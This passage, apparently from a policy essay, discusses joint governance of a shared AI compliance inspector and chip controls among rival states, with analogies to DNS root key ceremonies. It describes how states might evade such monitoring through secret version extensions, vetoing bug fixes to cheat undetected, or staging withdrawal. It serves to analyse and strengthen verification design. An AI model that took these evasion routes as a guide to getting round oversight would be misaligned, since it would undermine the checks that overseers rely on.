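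Aarne and Petrie also describe a government that secretly delays installing an update until its rivals have installed it, so that only that government can break the new rules. To prevent this, every inspection report could include proof of the version that produced it.

Nobody at the root key ceremonies held during the pandemic stood to gain if they failed, but rival governments would probably argue about whether an emergency existed.

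### When the blocs cannot agree

If the blocs rejected a new version, either inspection would stop or the old version would keep running. A bloc with something to hide would benefit from refusing if that stopped inspection, and a bloc that knew how to deceive the old version would benefit from refusing if that kept it running.

When root signatures expire, lookups fail for everyone who relies on validation, so the custodians share an interest in renewing them. Similarly, when the chips' rules expire, every owner loses the use of the chips. But when an inspector stops working, its owners suffer no such loss unless the agreement also requires them to stop their AI work.

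Even the chip design lets states blackmail one another. A state that had learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign an update, which would disable everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the current version. With three approvers and a majority rule, an extension needs two signatures, so two states could withhold theirs to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres.

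Two technical remedies have been proposed for secret extensions. Chips could prove which version they were running, although a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Or each approver's key could stay in a device that numbered its signatures and would not sign two conflicting versions. The details of such a device still need research.

Secret extensions would be easier to detect in a shared inspector if the parties accepted reports only from a version in their public log. They could let any one bloc extend the old version for up to six months in total. After that, the inspector would fall back to a simple program that compared metered computing power with an agreed limit. The chip reports describe a similar "baseline ruleset" that takes effect when the current rules expire. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a permanent fallback without its users' cooperation,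 which is a good reason to keep that program short.

### The 2016 safeguards among rival states

ICANN's community can replace the operator of the naming functions, send reviewers to examine its work, and veto some of the board's decisions. Rival states that share an inspector could use all three safeguards, but some would work better than others.

**A replaceable operator** would be the hardest to preserve. NTIA could replace the operator alone, but no bloc would let a rival do so. If every bloc had to consent, the one that benefited most from the current operator could block its replacement. A fixed term would force a decision, but any bloc could then threaten to let the term end without a successor. Keeping copies of the files in every bloc would at least let a new operator start quickly if the blocs agreed on one.

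**Outside review** would be much easier to keep because the reviewers would not have to agree. Rival governments would struggle to find an auditor they all trusted, but each could send its own team and publish its own findings. The governments would have to strictly limit what the teams could take away, since reviewers might see the secrets the inspector was meant to protect.

Vetoes would be stronger than at ICANN. Rival states have no equivalent of the California courts that can enforce the ICANN community's powers, but a device that required a signature from each bloc could itself block any update that a bloc refused to sign. The device could not remove a dishonest manager or compel anyone to hand over records. Vetoes would also be more dangerous than at ICANN, where almost everyone wants the root zone to keep working, because one of the rivals might prefer to have no inspector.

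### Refusing an update and leaving the agreement

A government that rejected an inspector update could affect the whole agreement, unlike a resolver operator that rejects a new root key. The other governments might stop accepting inspection if they could no longer check on their rival.

The others would also need to know who had refused. A party's signature can prove that it approved an update. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a party did not sign is harder and would probably need evidence from every device that held its private key. A formal vote with a written record would help, but a government could still vote against an update and secretly sign it.

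How suddenly a state could leave the agreement would depend on what the devices did. If they only verified compliance, a state could leave at any time, and its rivals could respond immediately. If they also enforced the rules, no state could remove the controls from its existing chips by itself, but one with its own chip factories could leave gradually by making new chips without them. Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable, because a state that broke the rules would have less time to build a lead.

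In their model of this choice, staying in the agreement has a value of 1, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the expected value of breaking the agreement is 1.5 × 0.9 × the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is better than staying only if that chance is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%.

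A dispute over an update could change the calculation. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning if the inspector works properly, so that breaking the agreement is worth 0.81. If it then vetoes the repair of a bug that would let it cheat undetected for months, its chance of winning rises to 80%. Breaking the agreement is now worth 1.08, which makes it the better choice. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is simple. States would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which would make breaking the agreement more tempting than it is in this calculation.

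A state might also join a treaty to prepare for leaving it. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, describes a country that joins, builds up its chip industry and then withdraws. The commentary recommends stricter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because factories keep producing for many years.

If states could leave an inspector agreement, it would need rules for departures. A notice period of, say, six months would give the others time to respond while inspection continued. The departing state would still know the inspector's weaknesses in detail, so the remaining parties would have to consider retraining the inspector. They would also need a new approval threshold. If A left under a five-of-seven rule, B and C would have only four signatures between them, too few to approve another update. They also couldn't approve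 a lower threshold unless the original agreement had provided for A's departure.

### Why rivals might still copy the root

Without joint control, whoever built the inspector could change it alone, just as a phone manufacturer can sign its own updates. Joint approval would prevent this if the device enforced it. Each bloc would know which version was running, have time to test the next one, and be able to stop a change it could not accept, all without having to trust the other blocs' promises.

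The root's custodians have held key ceremonies since 2010, and the published records let outsiders examine both normal ceremonies and exceptions. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* argues that this accountability is more worth copying than the ceremony's outward form. An automated update could be just as accountable if it divided powers among people, left evidence and let someone stop it.

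Rivals would also need to agree on very little: that a particular file had a particular hash, that each had tested it, and that nobody could replace it without their consent. When they did disagree, the dispute would concern a specific change their engineers could examine.

### How a shared signature could hide one party's control

Suppose A writes every update, trains the model in its own data centre and runs the inspector. Every quarter, the custodians from B and C fly in, compare 32 words and sign. They can veto an update, but they lack the expertise to write an alternative, and inspection will stop if they refuse. After five years they have approved all 20 updates. A can point to that record as proof of joint control, although A has made every important decision.

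The signatures would leave B and C worse off in one respect. If they later found that the inspector had favoured A, they would have to explain why they had approved it 20 times. If A had openly controlled the inspector, everyone would at least have known to treat its reports with caution.

Practice at the root partly supports this objection. The officers do not write the procedures, choose their successors or see the records that Verisign will sign. In an emergency, staff may open the officers' boxes without them. These limits matter less at the root than they would for an inspector, because outsiders can check a DNSSEC signature exactly, while an inspector can have hidden behaviour that nobody finds.

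A record without refusals would not settle the matter, just as it did not for NTIA's approvals of root zone changes. A rehearsal could give the blocs better evidence. B's engineers would build an update from the shared files without A's help, the custodians would approve it, and staff from C would install it at a site outside A's territory. If B and C could not do this, they could use their signatures to stop A's inspector but could not run one of their own.
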